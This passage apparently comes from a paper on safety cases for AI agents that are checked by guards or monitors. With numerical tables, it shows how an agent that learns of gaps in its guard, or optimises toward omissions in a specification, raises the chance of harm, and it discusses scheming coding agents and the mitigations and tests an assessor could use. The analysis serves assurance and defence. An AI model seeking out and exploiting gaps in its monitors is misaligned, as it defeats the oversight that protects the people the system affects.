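Suppose 1,000 plants each have an agent that issues 1,000 commands, and ten of the plants have a guard with a gap. If the agents do not respond to the gaps, each issues about one harmful command, and at most about ten of the million commands cause harm. If the agents in those ten plants learn of the gaps and half of their commands become harmful, up to 5,000 cause harm. The maximum share of commands that cause harm rises from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻³, although the guards have not changed.

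Littlewood and Rushby's pessimism about an imperfect monitor does not prevent this error. They allow for a monitor that misses every failure of the controller, but not for a controller that fails more often *because* the monitor is imperfect.

An agent does not have to be likely to find the gap for this to matter. The next table assumes that half of its commands are harmful if it finds the gap, and one in 1,000 otherwise:

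| Chance that the agent finds a gap, if there is one | Chance of a harmful command if the guard has a gap | Product with PB = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 6 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻³ |

A 0.2% chance of discovery is enough to double the product. An assessor who can say nothing about how the agent adapts must assume that every command will be harmful if the guard has a gap. The bound is then C + PB, and the agent's good record does not lower it. Keeping the second term at 10⁻⁵ would require a guard with a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁵, whereas Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible.

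Bengio and colleagues recognised this difficulty in 2024, when they listed as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risk. The 2026 proposal addresses part of the problem, because a predictor with no preference about the outcome should have no reason to help the agent. This is evidence about the guard, and therefore about PB, but it does not limit the chance that the agent will find an unintentional error in the guard.

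Adding a second guard helps less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, but different models can share errors, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. An agent that adapts to both guards may also find a command that gets past both.

Engineers can restore some of the independence by limiting what the agent can learn. They can train it without the guard, clear its memory between tasks, and stop it for human review after the first blocked command. They can also measure the missing probability by putting the agent in a simulated plant whose guard has a deliberate gap. If it issues no harmful commands in 3,000 independent trials, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻³. That bound holds only for gaps like the ones in the trials, and only if the agent behaves the same way in the simulation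 as in the real plant.

### Narrow functions and broad harms

The numbers are most believable when a guard protects something physical and easy to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in one place or for a limited time. The specification for such a device can be short, and much of the world model it needs is physics. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers who build a system for a specific job can list the harms it might cause, quantify them, and work out how dependable each part has to be.

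Numbers can help engineers compare designs even when the inputs are poor, as with the choice between shared and separate sensors. In the plant, an agent that exploits every gap contributes 500 times as much risk through the guard as one that does not respond to gaps, whether PB is 10⁻¹ or 10⁻³. The engineers therefore have a good reason to limit the agent's memory before they spend another year on the guard's proof. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case, even though they had trouble producing credible figures.

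These advantages shrink as the AI's job becomes more general. Nobody can list every harm that could follow from a chatbot's advice. Developers can use a measurable stand-in for harm, but it may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be very accurate to withstand an AI that plans well. Optimisation can lead such an AI straight to an omission in the specification, which makes the omission unlike a random fault.

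The guard may also need AI. A program can check a temperature against a limit, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning. A guard that uses machine learning has a failure rate and cannot plausibly be perfect, so the two-channel theorem no longer applies.

Finally, there may be no comparable systems on which to base an estimate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same assurance method to a coding agent that might scheme and to a future superintelligence. The coding agent's routes to harm are easier to list, and engineers can plausibly block them. For the superintelligence, the stakes are extreme and the uncertainty is deep. An assessor could still assign it a value of C, but would have no failure records, similar products or tests to support that value.

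### What evidence each side would accept

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think tests alone are enough for dangerous systems. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and would rely only on the top three levels for strong guarantees. At level 8, a tester knows how much of the range of possible inputs is unchecked. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10, people can also read and check the proof. They would not accept even a level-10 proof if the world model left out effects that matter to safety.

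Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence about the whole system in its intended use, including its guards and what happens when they fail. They would allow one AI to check another if the checker has a different design and is demonstrably more reliable. Tests can show greater reliability for ordinary errors, down to a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴. If the AI being checked can adapt, the tests would also have to measure how often it gets past the checker after having time to learn.

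People who distrust the numbers altogether would need to see predictions come true. Graydon and Holloway's proposed checks suit the guarded agent well. Several assessors could estimate PA separately before the agent goes into service, then compare their estimates with the guard's log. At 10,000 commands a day, a PA of 10⁻³ means about ten blocked commands a day, so a bad estimate would be obvious within a week. Accurate estimates would be a reason to trust the assessors more, but the log cannot confirm PB or C, because it does not record the harmful commands the guard failed to recognise.
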